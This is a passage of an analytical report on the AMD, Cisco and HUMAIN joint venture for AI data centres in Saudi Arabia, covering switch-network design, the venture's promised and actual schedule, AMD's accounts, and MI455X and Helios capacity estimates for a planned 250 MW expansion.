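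The N9364E-SG2 has two main ways to handle congestion. As a queue grows, the switch marks passing packets, and the sending card slows down in response (explicit congestion notification). If the queue still becomes too long, the switch sends a pause signal back along the link (priority flow control). Pausing prevents packet loss, but it can also delay unrelated traffic on that link and spread backwards through the network. Operators therefore try to tune the marking so that pauses are rare. Cisco promotes the G300's large shared memory partly by saying that it reduces pauses.

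### How many accelerators two tiers can connect

The size of a two-tier network depends on the number of ports per switch. The following calculation assumes one 400 Gb/s link per accelerator and switches with 128 ports of 400 Gb/s, which an N9364E-SG2 provides when its ports are split. HUMAIN has not disclosed its link speed or switch model.

In a non-blocking design, each leaf uses 64 ports for accelerators and 64 for spines. Each spine can connect to 128 leaves, one per port. The maximum is therefore

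128 leaves × 64 accelerators = 128 × 128 ÷ 2 = 8,192 accelerators

with 128 leaves and 64 spines. If the running cluster has fewer chips than that, two tiers are enough. The 13,000 GPUs that Tareq Amin mentioned for 2026 would not fit. HUMAIN would have several ways to connect them:

| Design for 13,000 accelerators | Switches (approximate) | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| One network with a third tier | 508 | More switches and longer paths |
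| Eight parallel two-tier networks, one for each chip position in a server | 305 | Traffic between different positions also has to cross a server's internal links |
| Two separate clusters of 6,500 | 305 | No job can use more than 6,500 chips at full network speed |

The third tier increases the number of switches by two thirds but adds little to electricity use. At their typical power, 508 switches would draw about 0.5 MW, compared with 18.2 MW for the accelerators.

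HUMAIN could also give up the non-blocking design. If each leaf had 96 links to accelerators and 32 to spines, two tiers would reach 12,288 chips, which is still slightly too few. Traffic between leaves could also fall to a third of full speed, though that might be a sensible saving for inference.

Slower links are another option. With its ports split eight ways, the N9364E-SG2 has 512 links of 100 Gb/s, and four parallel two-tier networks built this way could give every accelerator 400 Gb/s in total. Brinkmann and Söldner report in *Cisco* that the G300 can also have up to 512 ports, but each runs at 200 Gb/s. By the same formula, two tiers of such switches would reach 131,072 endpoints. Chipmakers advertise port counts as well as speed because switches with more ports can connect more endpoints in the same number of tiers.

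### Ethernet, InfiniBand and NVLink

Cisco's network uses Ethernet, the standard found in most offices and data centres. The main alternative for linking AI servers is InfiniBand, designed for supercomputers. An InfiniBand sender transmits only when the next device has reported free memory, so congestion does not normally cause packet loss. Ethernet needs the marking and pausing described above to lose almost as few packets.

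Nvidia's NVLink connects GPUs inside a server or rack. In the NVL72 rack, it gives each GPU 18 times the speed of a 400 Gb/s link. Large Nvidia clusters use Ethernet or InfiniBand to connect the racks to each other. HUMAIN's cluster uses AMD's own direct links instead of NVLink.

| | Ethernet | InfiniBand | NVLink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use in AI clusters | Between servers | Between servers | Within a server or rack |
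| Who controls the specification | IEEE, a standards body | InfiniBand Trade Association, an industry group | Nvidia |
| Supply of the fastest switches | Several competing companies | In practice, Nvidia | Nvidia |

InfiniBand is an open standard, but Nvidia has dominated its supply since buying the manufacturer Mellanox in 2020. An AMD cluster that used InfiniBand would depend on AMD's main competitor for its network. Ethernet buyers have more choice. For example, TechInformed mentions a rival HPE switch that has the same 102.4 Tb/s bandwidth as the G300 and uses a Broadcom chip. Nvidia also sells Ethernet switches.

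The best public evidence that Ethernet can match InfiniBand in large-scale training comes from Meta. Its paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes two clusters, one using each technology, both with 400 Gb/s links. Meta tuned them to equivalent performance and trained its largest model, with 405 billion parameters, on the Ethernet cluster. That cluster had about 24,000 GPUs and a three-tier network, whose top tier had only a seventh of the capacity needed for non-blocking traffic. Ethernet therefore works at well above 13,000 accelerators, even with reduced capacity in the top tier. However, Meta used Nvidia GPUs and non-Cisco switches, and few operators can match its network engineers.

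There is no comparable public test of Cisco's switches with MI355X chips. Converge Digest reports Cisco's claim that the G300 achieves up to 33% higher network utilisation and 28% faster job completion than "non-optimized designs". That comparison does not show how the chip would perform against a well-tuned InfiniBand network. MLPerf results do not isolate the network's performance either, since they measure accelerators, software and network together.

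### How open the network is

Cisco's network architecture "is designed to be open and interoperable", according to the release. That description fits the connections well, because the N9364E-SG2 uses standard Ethernet, standard routing protocols and two common optical module formats, QSFP-DD and OSFP. HUMAIN could connect AMD servers today and another manufacturer's later, or add switches from a Cisco competitor, without replacing the whole network.

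The claim is weaker for the switch's software. The data sheet lists Cisco's own operating system, NX-OS. The management software, Nexus Dashboard, requires paid licences for its main functions. The "visibility and centralized control" promised in the release probably refers to such software. A network team that writes its procedures around it would find it expensive to change suppliers, even though the same cables would fit another supplier's switches.

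Cisco also offers a more open alternative to NX-OS. SONiC is an open-source operating system that runs on switches from many manufacturers. Cisco supports it on the G300 and on the 8100 Series, which includes models with the same 64 ports of 800 Gb/s. Cisco expanded its SONiC support at an industry conference in October 2026, as Narcisi reported in *OCP 2026* (2026). On the same day, Cisco (2026) and Nvidia announced plans for a new optical module format, which Narcisi describes as an open specification. The project's partners have not said which operating system HUMAIN's switches use. If they use NX-OS, the network would be interoperable but only partly open.

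### Cisco's orders from sovereign customers

Cisco reports one combined figure for AI orders from businesses, "neoclouds" (smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) and sovereign customers, the category that most likely includes HUMAIN. Chief executive Chuck Robbins put these orders at over $400 million for the quarter that ended on 25 July 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Cisco’s AI bet pays off with record Q4, $4B order haul*. Futurum Group's *Cisco Q4 FY 2026 Earnings Point to Broader AI Infrastructure Demand* reports a total above $1 billion for the fiscal year.

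Robbins had predicted in November 2025 that this business would grow in the second half of the fiscal year, according to Constellation Research's *Cisco delivers strong Q1, starts to capture AI infrastructure spend*. The figures are consistent with that, since the final quarter brought in up to about 40% of the year's orders. They don't show how much, if any, came from HUMAIN.

The hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, still ordered about nine times as much as this group, placing $9.3 billion in AI orders with Cisco in the same year (Cisco, 2026). Orders take time to become sales, and Cisco recorded only about $4 billion in revenue from hyperscalers' AI purchases that year. In November it raised its fiscal 2027 forecast for this revenue from $7.5 billion to $9 billion, as Narcisi reported in *Cisco CEO Sees 'Multi-Billion-Dollar Networking Super Cycle' As Agentic AI Demand Surges* (2026).

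The Saudi project therefore matters to Cisco more as a way into a newer market than for its present size. An analyst cited by Fierce Network says Cisco plans to stop using other firms' switch chips by fiscal 2029. The project suits that plan because every Silicon One sale helps pay for designing the next chip. Cisco is due to invest in the joint venture as well as supply it, so it would benefit from the venture's success as well as from selling it the network.

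## The joint venture and its schedule since May 2025

AMD and HUMAIN agreed in May 2025 to build AI computing centres together, and in November they and Cisco announced plans for a joint venture. The long-term target doubled between the two announcements, from 500 MW to 1 GW. The near-term schedule has slipped. In November 2025 the partners expected the venture to start operating in 2026, with a first installation of 100 MW. By August 2026 they were planning their next large installation for 2027 and no longer mentioned the 100 MW installation.

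### The agreement of May 2025

AMD and HUMAIN announced their first agreement on 13 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Saudi Arabia and one day after PIF launched HUMAIN. AMD (2025) wrote that the two companies would invest up to $10 billion to deploy 500 MW over five years in a chain of computing centres from Saudi Arabia to the United States. HUMAIN would handle the buildings, power systems and fibre links, and AMD would supply chips and software. AMD did not say how the two would split the cost.

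It is unclear how firm the 500 MW figure was. The main text of the release uses "up to" only for the money, but AMD's cautionary statement at the end has "up to 500 megawatts". Middle East AI News' *Saudi forms AI-focused $10B joint venture with AMD*, based partly on an interview with the AMD executive Keith Strier, treats 500 MW as the minimum.

The same article gives the project's earliest deadline, a first 50 MW by the fourth quarter of 2025. AMD's release does not include that milestone, so the article is the only source for the date. It carries a note that AI helped to write and edit it.

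AMD itself promised "multi-exaflop capacity by early 2026", a much lower target than the 50 MW that Middle East AI News reported. AMD did not name a number format. If it meant 8-bit arithmetic, 400 MI355X chips would supply two exaflops, filling 50 servers and needing less than 1 MW. A 50 MW site could hold about 24,000 of the same chips, with a combined peak of roughly 120 exaflops. On that basis, HUMAIN could have kept AMD's promise with about a sixtieth of the reported capacity.

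Middle East AI News also described the deal as a joint venture that would create a new Saudi-based company, with Cisco as a partner. AMD's release mentions neither a joint venture nor Cisco. The article was probably right about the parties' plans, but its headline was premature, since six months later the companies were still planning to establish the venture.

### The terms announced in November 2025

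The plan became public on 19 November 2025, the week Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman met Trump in Washington. According to AMD (2025), AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN would be the founding investors, and the venture would combine HUMAIN's data centres with equipment from AMD and Cisco. The partners expected it to begin operations in 2026. They planned a first phase of 100 MW with AMD's MI450 chips and up to 1 GW by 2030, and hoped to reach "multiple gigawatts" later.

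The three chief executives added in an interview for Reuters' *AMD, Cisco and Saudi's Humain launch AI joint venture* (2025) that AMD and Cisco would be minority shareholders and share in the venture's profits and losses, while HUMAIN would take the lead. The venture did not yet have a name. Tareq Amin said that the video-generation company Luma AI had contracted for the entire first 100 MW. Construction had not begun and was planned for 2026.

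The executives did not disclose the size of the stakes, which would determine each partner's proportion of any losses. AMD and Cisco would also be selling equipment to the venture, so either could profit from those sales even in years when the venture lost money. HUMAIN has no hardware sales to offset its share of losses, though it may earn something from supplying data-centre space.

AMD and Cisco are also to be the venture's "exclusive technology partners", which presumably means that it will buy accelerators only from AMD and networking equipment only from Cisco. The exclusivity does not cover HUMAIN's other business. In October 2026 HUMAIN expanded its agreement with Nvidia by 84 MW, including 50 MW for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). If AMD's chips arrive late or customers prefer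 Nvidia's, HUMAIN can build outside the venture. AMD and Cisco have no comparable alternative within the Saudi project, which may be why Cisco offered its sales force to help find customers for the new data centres.

The partners did not explain how the 1 GW relates to the earlier 500 MW. They described the venture as an advance on the May partnership, which suggests that the 1 GW includes the 500 MW. If the two were separate, AMD and HUMAIN would be planning 1.5 GW together, a total that none of the three companies has used. Neither the November nor the August release mentions the earlier $10 billion figure or gives a budget.

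### Promised and actual dates

| Announced | Promise | AMD chips | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, in Middle East AI News | First 50 MW | Not specified | End of 2025 | Date passed without a public sign of 50 MW |
| May 2025 | "Multi-exaflop" capacity | "Next-gen AI silicon" | Early 2026 | MI355X system live by 31 August 2026, start date unknown |
| May 2025 | 500 MW | Not specified | May 2030 | Apparently part of the 1 GW plan |
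| November 2025 | Venture begins operations | None | 2026 | Partners have not said that it has |
| November 2025 | First phase of 100 MW | MI450 | Construction in 2026, no completion date | Absent from the August 2026 release |
| November 2025 | Up to 1 GW | Not specified | 2030 | Partners repeated it in August 2026 |
| August 2026 | Up to 250 MW | MI400 Series | Deployment from 2027, first capacity in the second half | Planned |

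The MI355X cluster is the only equipment known to be in service. If it contains all 13,000 GPUs that Amin mentioned for 2026, it needs at most about 29 MW. That would be 58% of the capacity that Middle East AI News expected eight months earlier, and the real share is probably lower.

The cluster may nevertheless have fulfilled AMD's "multi-exaflop" promise, which would require only a few hundred MI355X chips. The partners have not said when HUMAIN switched the system on, so it is unclear whether it did so by early 2026.

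The later releases also describe a narrower plan. Neither mentions the American data centres in the May 2025 agreement, and by August 2026 the partners had stopped mentioning multiple gigawatts. Companies often drop phrases between press releases, so this is weak evidence that the plan changed. But HUMAIN and AMD have not announced an American site under the agreement in any of the three releases.

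### What happened to the 100 MW phase

The August 2026 release does not mention the 100 MW figure, the name MI450 or Luma AI. AMD and its partners call the 250 MW the "next phase" of the venture without saying what the previous phase was.

The most likely explanation is that the partners enlarged the 100 MW phase and postponed it. The MI450 belongs to the MI400 Series, which they now plan to install from 2027, so the same chips could be arriving later and in greater numbers. This fits AMD's production schedule. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that Lisa Su told analysts volume shipments of the MI455X began only in the third quarter of 2026, so a large MI400 Series installation could hardly have been in service in Saudi Arabia before the last months of that year. American export licensing may also have caused some of the delay.

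The MI355X cluster may instead have replaced the first phase. HUMAIN would then have started with an older chip that it could get sooner, at no more than about 30% of the planned size. Luma AI would still be waiting for most of the capacity it had contracted for, unless it has changed its order.

The 100 MW could also be a separate project that is still under way. In its results of 4 August 2026, AMD (2026) listed HUMAIN among the companies deploying Helios, its rack-scale system for the MI455X. Four weeks later, the three partners said their own deployment of that chip generation would come in 2027. HUMAIN may have received a few early racks for testing, or AMD may have counted customers that had only placed orders. In November, Su named Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle as lead customers with Helios racks already running. Her list did not include HUMAIN, but it was not meant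 to be complete.

When the next installation is finished, the venture will have up to 250 MW if that figure includes the postponed first phase, but could have up to 350 MW if the first phase is separate. The partners did not specify which in their release about the venture's progress.

### Whether the running cluster belongs to the venture

If the venture owns the MI355X cluster, it started operations on schedule, and AMD and Cisco share in the cluster's profits and losses. If HUMAIN alone owns the cluster, the venture has no known equipment in service a year after the partners announced it.

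The best evidence that the venture owns the installation is the phrase "next phase" in the release. Evertiq's headline adds little support, because the article's summary links only the 250 MW to the venture. Amin's statement in the release is evidence against the venture's ownership, since he says the installation demonstrates HUMAIN's own ability to "build, operate and deliver" such systems.

HUMAIN could have bought the cluster under the May 2025 agreement while the partners were still negotiating the second one. Under the May agreement, AMD supplied technology and HUMAIN built and ran the data centres, so they didn't need a third company. AMD launched the MI355X one month after signing, and the chip fits that agreement's promise of "next-gen AI silicon" much better than it fits the November plan, which specified the MI450. This is an inference from dates and chip names, but it is a simpler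 explanation because it doesn't require the venture to have changed its first phase.

### Whether the venture legally exists

The August release does not give the venture's name, place of registration or shareholdings. The partners call it "previously announced", which does not show whether it had been registered as a company.

The cautionary statements give better clues about whether the joint venture has been formed. Cisco's August 2026 notice refers to the venture's "consummation", but the sentence is identical to one in its November 2025 notice. Cisco evidently reused the old text, so the word is weak evidence of the venture's status in August. AMD's November 2025 notice listed the "expected timing and formation of the joint venture" among its forward-looking statements. Its August 2026 notice no longer mentions formation and refers to the expected benefits of "AMD's joint venture with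 Cisco and HUMAIN", which suggests that the venture already existed.

AMD's edit makes it somewhat more likely than not that the partners had formed the venture by August. But the edit is weak evidence because it was made to legal boilerplate, and a company would normally announce such a deal after completing it.

AMD's last quarterly report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before the August announcement, *Form 10-Q* (2026), covers the quarter that ended on 27 June. Its financial statements and notes do not name HUMAIN, so they do not settle the matter. The report does describe AMD's agreements with OpenAI and Meta, each of which intends to deploy up to 6 GW of AMD GPUs.

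Where a stake in the venture would appear depends on how much influence it gives AMD. Under American accounting rules, an investor with significant influence over a company, which usually means a holding of 20% to 50%, applies the equity method. It records its share of the company's profit or loss in its own results without adding the company's sales and debts to its accounts. A smaller stake in an unlisted company would normally go under "non-marketable equity securities". Both categories grew in the first half of 2026:

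| Item in AMD's accounts | 27 December 2025 | 27 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Equity-method investments | $176 million | $302 million |
| Non-marketable equity securities | $1.1 billion | $1.7 billion |

AMD's share of profits accounts for only $12 million of the $126 million increase in the first row, so AMD probably put new money into at least one of the companies, though it does not say which. Its dealings with the equity-method companies were mainly for chip assembly and testing, which does not sound like a Saudi data-centre business. AMD also reports no obligation to fund these companies, so if the venture was among them in June, AMD had not committed to pay for the expansion.

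Two of AMD's other financial commitments could conceivably involve HUMAIN. AMD had guaranteed data-centre leases for unnamed commercial partners and could owe up to $4.1 billion if they defaulted. After 27 June it also committed to invest up to $5.0 billion through fiscal 2028, subject to conditions. That period includes the Saudi installation planned for 2027, but AMD does not name the recipients, and it has much larger customers than HUMAIN.

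The lack of any mention of HUMAIN in the accounts is not strong evidence that the venture did not exist. AMD had $84.5 billion in assets, so a $100 million stake would be about 0.1% of the total, too small to require a separate entry. But the accounts make it unlikely that AMD had put several billion dollars into the venture by June.

### How credible "on track" is

AMD also said in May 2025 that its collaboration with HUMAIN was "on track" to activate multi-exaflop capacity by early 2026. The first public confirmation of a live system came at the end of August. The current claim refers to the target of up to 1 GW by 2030, which the partners have not changed since they set it and, in that narrow sense, have not missed.

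HUMAIN has put a large AMD system into service with a Cisco network, so its engineers have experience they lacked in May 2025. AMD's next generation of chips is in volume production, and its customers plan roughly 3 GW of deployments in 2027. Su said in November that AMD knew which data centres those GPUs would go to and had good information about their land and power. The Saudi plan for up to 250 MW would be about 8% of that total, if AMD counts it there, so it does not depend on an unusual increase in AMD's output. As a part-owner, AMD would also have a reason to keep the venture supplied when chips are scarce, although OpenAI and Meta are far more important to its sales.

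The required pace is the main reason to doubt the schedule. If all 250 MW were running by the end of 2027, the venture would have to add 250 MW a year for the next three years to reach the full gigawatt by the end of 2030. If "by 2030" means before that year begins, it would have to add 375 MW a year. In the fifteen months after the first agreement, HUMAIN brought at most about 29 MW of known AMD capacity into service, or about 23 MW a year. Saudi Arabia's total data centre capacity grew by less than 100 MW a year between 2021 and early 2026, according to official Saudi figures.

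The first installation in a new country is usually the slowest, and later ones can reuse its designs, suppliers and staff. The venture can therefore be expected to speed up, but it needs to do so more than tenfold, and the 2027 phase will probably come late in the year even if it goes to plan. A few working racks by December 2027 would meet the partners' forecast but leave nearly the whole gigawatt to be installed in the last three years.

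## The expansion of up to 250 MW planned for 2027

The joint venture's next installation is to combine AMD's MI400 Series accelerators, EPYC processors and ROCm software with networking and "critical infrastructure" from Cisco. AMD and its partners plan to start deploying it in 2027 and expect the first capacity to come online in the second half of that year. At the full 250 MW, it could hold roughly 49,000 to 65,000 MI400 accelerators, while the cluster now running probably has no more than 13,000 older ones. AMD was shipping the MI400 accelerators in volume by late 2026, but several of its other customers have far larger orders than HUMAIN.

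### MI400, MI450 and MI455X

AMD uses overlapping names for this generation of chips. It launched the MI400 Series on 23 July 2026, and Tom's Hardware lists the models in that family as the MI430X, the MI440X and the MI455X. The MI455X is the model for large AI systems, and AMD's biggest customers are installing it.

"MI450 Series" is an older name that AMD has never fully dropped. In October 2025, AMD used it for the chips in a 72-accelerator rack with nearly the same specifications as today's MI455X rack. A month later, AMD (2025) used it for the chips in the joint venture's original 100 MW phase. In November 2026, AMD still credited "MI450 Series GPUs" with part of its record data-centre sales (Pawar, 2026, *AMD Q3 2026 Earnings*). The change from "MI450" to "MI400" between the two Saudi releases therefore probably doesn't mean that the partners chose a different chip.

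The new wording leaves the partners more choice. The MI430X also belongs to the MI400 Series, and AMD markets it for scientific computing and "sovereign AI", the term they use for the Saudi project. It has as much memory as the MI455X but reaches only 9.2 petaflops in four-bit arithmetic, less than a quarter of the MI455X's speed. Its strength is the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific simulations need. HUMAIN mainly rents out capacity for AI models, so the MI455X would suit it much better.

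The partners also didn't specify Helios, AMD's rack-scale system, in the August release. Helios is a cabinet of 72 MI455X chips linked closely enough to work as one machine. AMD's July launch announcement, *AAI 2026* (2026), lists HUMAIN among the companies choosing Helios, and AMD designed the MI455X for this rack. But AMD also offers MI400 Series chips for more traditional supercomputer layouts. Helios is the most likely choice for Saudi Arabia, though the partners have not confirmed it.

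### What the new chip changes

AMD publishes the following peak figures for the MI455X, shown here beside those of the chip now running in Saudi Arabia:

| | MI355X | MI455X | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (HBM) | 288 GB | 432 GB | 1.5 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 23.3 TB/s | 2.9 times |
| Peak speed in MXFP4 | 10.1 petaflops | 40.3 petaflops | 4 times |
| Peak speed in MXFP6 | 10.1 petaflops | 20.1 petaflops | 2 times |
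| Peak speed in FP8 | 5.0 petaflops | 20.1 petaflops | 4 times |
| Peak speed in FP16 | 2.5 petaflops | 5.0 petaflops | 2 times |
| Link speed to nearby chips, each way | 0.54 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 3.3 times |
| Accelerators in one closely linked group | 8 | 72 | 9 times |

An older brochure from AMD has a memory bandwidth of 19.6 TB/s, and some press coverage still uses rack totals based on it.

The MI455X can read its whole memory in about 0.019 seconds, half the time the MI355X needs, even though it has 50% more memory. If a model fills the memory and uses all of it for each token, the maximum speed for a single user rises from about 28 to 54 tokens per second.

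The new chip's arithmetic speed has grown more than its memory speed. It can perform about 860 8-bit operations per byte fetched, so it needs to process roughly 430 tokens at once to keep its arithmetic circuits busy, up from about 315 on the MI355X. An operator with many simultaneous users will therefore gain more from the upgrade than one with few.

The MI355X has the same peak speed for six-bit and four-bit numbers, but on the MI455X the peak speed for six-bit numbers is half that for four-bit numbers.

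### How a Helios rack works

A Helios rack holds 18 trays, each with four accelerators and one EPYC processor of the new "Venice" generation. AMD (2026) lists 31 terabytes of memory per rack, 1.7 petabytes per second of memory bandwidth, and peak speeds of 2.9 exaflops in 4-bit and 1.4 exaflops in 8-bit arithmetic. The cabinet is 120 cm wide, twice the usual width, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive*. It needs 385 litres of coolant a minute to remove up to 245 kW of heat.

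Six further trays contain switches that connect the accelerators to each other. Data passes through only one switch on its way between any two of the 72 chips. The links use UALink, an open standard that lets one accelerator read and write another's memory directly, and Helios carries UALink traffic over Ethernet hardware. AMD advertises 3.6 TB/s per chip, a figure that counts both directions:

72 chips × 3.6 TB/s ≈ 260 TB/s for the whole rack

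Each chip can send data at 1.8 TB/s in one direction, 36 times the speed of a 400 Gb/s network link. The chip's own memory is about 13 times faster than this sending rate, so software has to place data carefully even within a rack.

The benefit is greatest for models too large to fit on a few chips. If an operator spread DeepSeek V4 Pro evenly over a Helios rack in MXFP4, its 850 GB of parameters would take 12 GB on each chip and leave about 420 GB for users' long prompts and conversations. Helios removes the hardware part of the MI355X's weakness in running models across more than eight chips, but AMD still needs software that uses the links well.

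AMD claims that the MI455X produces 34 times as many tokens per second as the MI355X, based on a test of one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, in four-bit arithmetic. Peak arithmetic speed rose only fourfold and memory bandwidth less than threefold, so most of the claimed gain must come from the links between chips, the software and the test conditions AMD chose. HUMAIN's customers are unlikely to see a similar gain on every model. AMD also says that Helios delivers up to 30% more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, but that figure relies on AMD's own estimates of both systems' speed and rental prices.

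Cisco's part probably begins outside the rack, because AMD supplies the switch trays and network cards within it. In a brochure, AMD gives each accelerator up to three 800 Gb/s links to other racks, six times the capacity of a single 400 Gb/s link. That makes 216 links per rack. In a non-blocking two-tier network, each of them needs three switch ports: one facing the accelerator, one facing the upper tier and one in the upper tier itself. With Cisco's 64-port switches, a rack would need

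216 × 3 ÷ 64 ≈ 10 switches

At 900 racks, Cisco could sell the venture about 9,000 switches. HUMAIN might save money by using fewer links, particularly if it mainly runs inference.

### How many accelerators 250 MW could power

The estimate starts from the power of one rack. AMD and the French electrical-equipment maker Schneider Electric have published a reference design, or standard plan, for data centres with Helios. It allows for racks of up to 246 kW and a PUE as low as 1.12 at full load, according to Mining Weekly's *Schneider Electric and AMD Release First Helios Platform Reference Design* (2026). The industry average is closer to 1.5, as Fierce Network's *Schneider Electric, AMD unveil Helios AI blueprint* (2026) notes. These two PUE values give a high and a low case if the 250 MW covers the whole site:

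- Low case: 250 MW ÷ 1.5 ÷ 0.246 MW per rack ≈ 678 racks, or about 49,000 accelerators.
- High case: 250 MW ÷ 1.12 ÷ 0.246 MW per rack ≈ 907 racks, or about 65,000 accelerators.

The next table applies the same method to 1 GW and compares the results with the 13,000 AMD GPUs that Tareq Amin said HUMAIN would deploy in 2026, according to Middle East AI News. It treats all 13,000 as MI355X chips.

| | 13,000 MI355X | 250 MW, low | 250 MW, high | 1 GW, low | 1 GW, high |
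|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 13,000 | 49,000 | 65,000 | 195,000 | 261,000 |
| Helios racks | none | 678 | 907 | 2,710 | 3,630 |
| Memory (petabytes) | 3.7 | 21 | 28 | 84 | 113 |
| Peak FP8 speed (exaflops) | 65 | 980 | 1,310 | 3,920 | 5,250 |

The full 250 MW would therefore have four to five times as many accelerators as the 13,000-chip cluster and 15 to 20 times its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. It would use about nine times as much power.

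If the partners' 250 MW counts only the computing equipment, the site could hold about 73,000 accelerators. The network, storage and ordinary servers outside the racks would reduce that number, and the ten switches per rack alone would add about 4% to each rack's power use. But racks may draw less than the design maximum of 246 kW in normal operation, so an operator who measured the real load could fit more of them into the same supply.

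The 1 GW columns are only illustrative. AMD plans to release the MI500 Series in 2027 and the MI600 Series in 2028, so racks the venture installs near 2030 will probably contain newer chips with different power needs.

The MI455X is faster per kilowatt than AMD's MI355X in 8-bit arithmetic, but not in 16-bit. At 246 kW per rack, the MI455X offers 5.9 petaflops of 8-bit arithmetic per kilowatt, compared with 3.2 for a 200 kW rack of MI355X chips. In 16-bit arithmetic, the MI455X reaches about 1.5 petaflops per kilowatt and the MI355X about 1.6. A customer who trains models in 16-bit numbers would get more memory and faster links from the new system, but no more peak speed in that format for the same power.

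The reference design also shows that the partners could say the expansion had started after installing little equipment. Its largest cluster has 10.4 MW of computing capacity, enough for 42 racks with 3,024 accelerators. Those racks would have a peak of 61 exaflops in FP8, nearly as much as all 13,000 MI355X chips combined. By that measure, about 5% of the planned 250 MW could almost double HUMAIN's AMD capacity.

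### Production in late 2026

In July 2026 AMD described Helios as "now in production", but some outside observers expected it to take longer. ABI Research, a technology-analysis firm, expected engineering samples in the second half of 2026 and mass production in the second quarter of 2027. The Next Web's *AMD’s Helios puts 72 GPUs and 31 terabytes of HBM4* (2026) gives the same timetable, and Fierce Network also expected volume shipments in 2027.

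AMD's results of 3 November 2026 are evidence against the slower schedule, at least for the chip. Volume shipments had begun by then, and Kovar quotes Lisa Su as saying that customers were "running their latest models and workloads on Helios", which they would not normally do on engineering samples.

Her statement is less conclusive about complete racks. She spoke of lead customers' "first" racks, which could be a handful at each company. HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro, which build servers for many of AMD's other customers, were not due to start shipping Helios systems until the fourth quarter. *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장* (박, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta was testing early systems. AMD could be shipping many chips while its partners are still learning to assemble, cool and test racks in large numbers.

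AMD's sales forecast suggests that it expects production to rise quickly. 박 reports that AMD predicted revenue of about $17 billion for the fourth quarter, up from $13.4 billion in the third, and growth of more than 80% in 2027. The new EPYC processors will account for some of this increase. But AMD expects data-centre chips to provide about 80% of its 2027 revenue, and would have trouble meeting that forecast if Helios were badly delayed.

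### Limits on chips and memory

Memory is one of the most likely bottlenecks. Each MI455X carries 12 stacks of HBM4, the newest type of high-bandwidth memory, while the MI355X has eight stacks of an older type. The 250 MW phase would need about 590,000 to 780,000 stacks. In the cautionary statement attached to the August release, AMD lists memory among the components whose availability could affect its plans.

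Su told analysts in November that higher memory and component costs had already weakened PC sales. AMD was planning for PC unit sales to fall by a double-digit percentage in 2027, according to Kovar. Weak PC demand could free some manufacturing capacity for data-centre chips, but AMD would still need more HBM and advanced packaging, which joins the memory stacks and processor chiplets into one unit.

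An analyst asked Su whether AMD could sell more if it had more components. According to Kovar's summary, Su replied that AMD was working with suppliers to secure wafers, substrates, packaging and memory, and saw a good opportunity to increase supply. She said demand was strong but did not promise that supply would meet all of it.

### Customers with larger orders

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have agreements with AMD for a total of up to 14 GW, though the deployments will span years and may use several generations of chips.

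| Customer | Size of the plan | Helios schedule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 6 GW | First capacity expected from the fourth quarter of 2026, with deployments accelerating through 2027 |
| Meta | Up to 6 GW | Testing since July 2026, before large-scale deployment |
| Anthropic | Up to 2 GW of MI455X | First racks running by November 2026 |
| Microsoft | Not disclosed | AMD planned first shipments for the second half of 2026 |
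| Joint venture with HUMAIN | Up to 250 MW | First capacity expected in the second half of 2027, if it uses Helios |

AMD (2026) announced on 20 July that Microsoft will use the racks to run advanced AI models on its Azure cloud. The 250 MW for Saudi Arabia is less than 2% of the 14 GW.

AMD has not published the order in which it will supply these customers. The Saudi venture's small size could help it, since AMD could fill its order without taking much from other customers. If AMD's customers install about 3 GW in 2027, they will add an average of 58 MW a week, so 250 MW would be just over four weeks' worth. The 3 GW figure comes from an analyst's question to Su, and Kovar does not report that Su corrected it.

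AMD could also easily postpone the Saudi venture's order because it is small. OpenAI's deployments are due to accelerate throughout 2027, and the venture will want its first racks in the same months. If there are too few racks for both, delaying OpenAI's by a quarter would hurt AMD's sales much more than delaying HUMAIN's.

### What this means for delivery in late 2027

The previous generation is a rough guide to timing. The partners announced that the Saudi cluster was live almost 15 months after AMD launched the MI355X. The same gap after the MI455X's launch would put the expansion in October 2027, within the partners' forecast. HUMAIN's experience running AMD systems could shorten the wait, but it would also be installing AMD's first rack-scale product, which requires much denser power and cooling than MI355X servers.

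On ABI Research's slower schedule, mass production would begin only a few months before the Saudi racks are due, and the venture would be competing with the large AI companies for some of the first racks. On AMD's own schedule, production would have been under way for a year or more by then.

HUMAIN's engineers may not be able to use the reference design unchanged. Rob Bunger of Schneider Electric told Fierce Network that it could shorten the design of a typical project by months. But by July 2026 the companies had validated it only against American electrical standards, and Mining Weekly reports that they planned to add international standards later. If the Saudi sites need the international version, the venture will have to wait for it or adapt the existing design.

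Getting the MI455X after OpenAI and Anthropic would help HUMAIN, because those companies will meet many of the early problems first. Early users of a new chip often get poor speeds, as those who ran DeepSeek V4 on the MI355X did. AMD and Anthropic plan to use Claude models to speed up ROCm development, and OpenAI is adapting its Triton programming tools to the new chip. HUMAIN could use any improvements that AMD adds to the public version of ROCm from the day it starts using the chip, although the AI companies may keep some of the tuning for their own models private.

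AMD plans to release the MI500 Series in 2027, so HUMAIN could again be offering customers a chip whose successor is already on the market, as it did with the MI355X. By then, the largest AI companies might be moving to the MI500, which would make MI455X racks easier to obtain but reduce the rent HUMAIN can charge for them.

AMD has responded to doubts about 2027 by saying that it planned the expansion with its customers. Kovar reports that Su said in November that AMD was "very positive about the data center growth into 2027". She was speaking about customers in general and did not mention Saudi Arabia. The chip supply appears sufficient for a first group of racks in late 2027, but the sites would also have to be ready and the US government would have to license the export. To have all 250 MW running by the end of that year, the venture would need to install some 700 to 900 racks within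 about six months, which the partners have not promised to do.

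## Sites, electricity, cooling and the risk of attack

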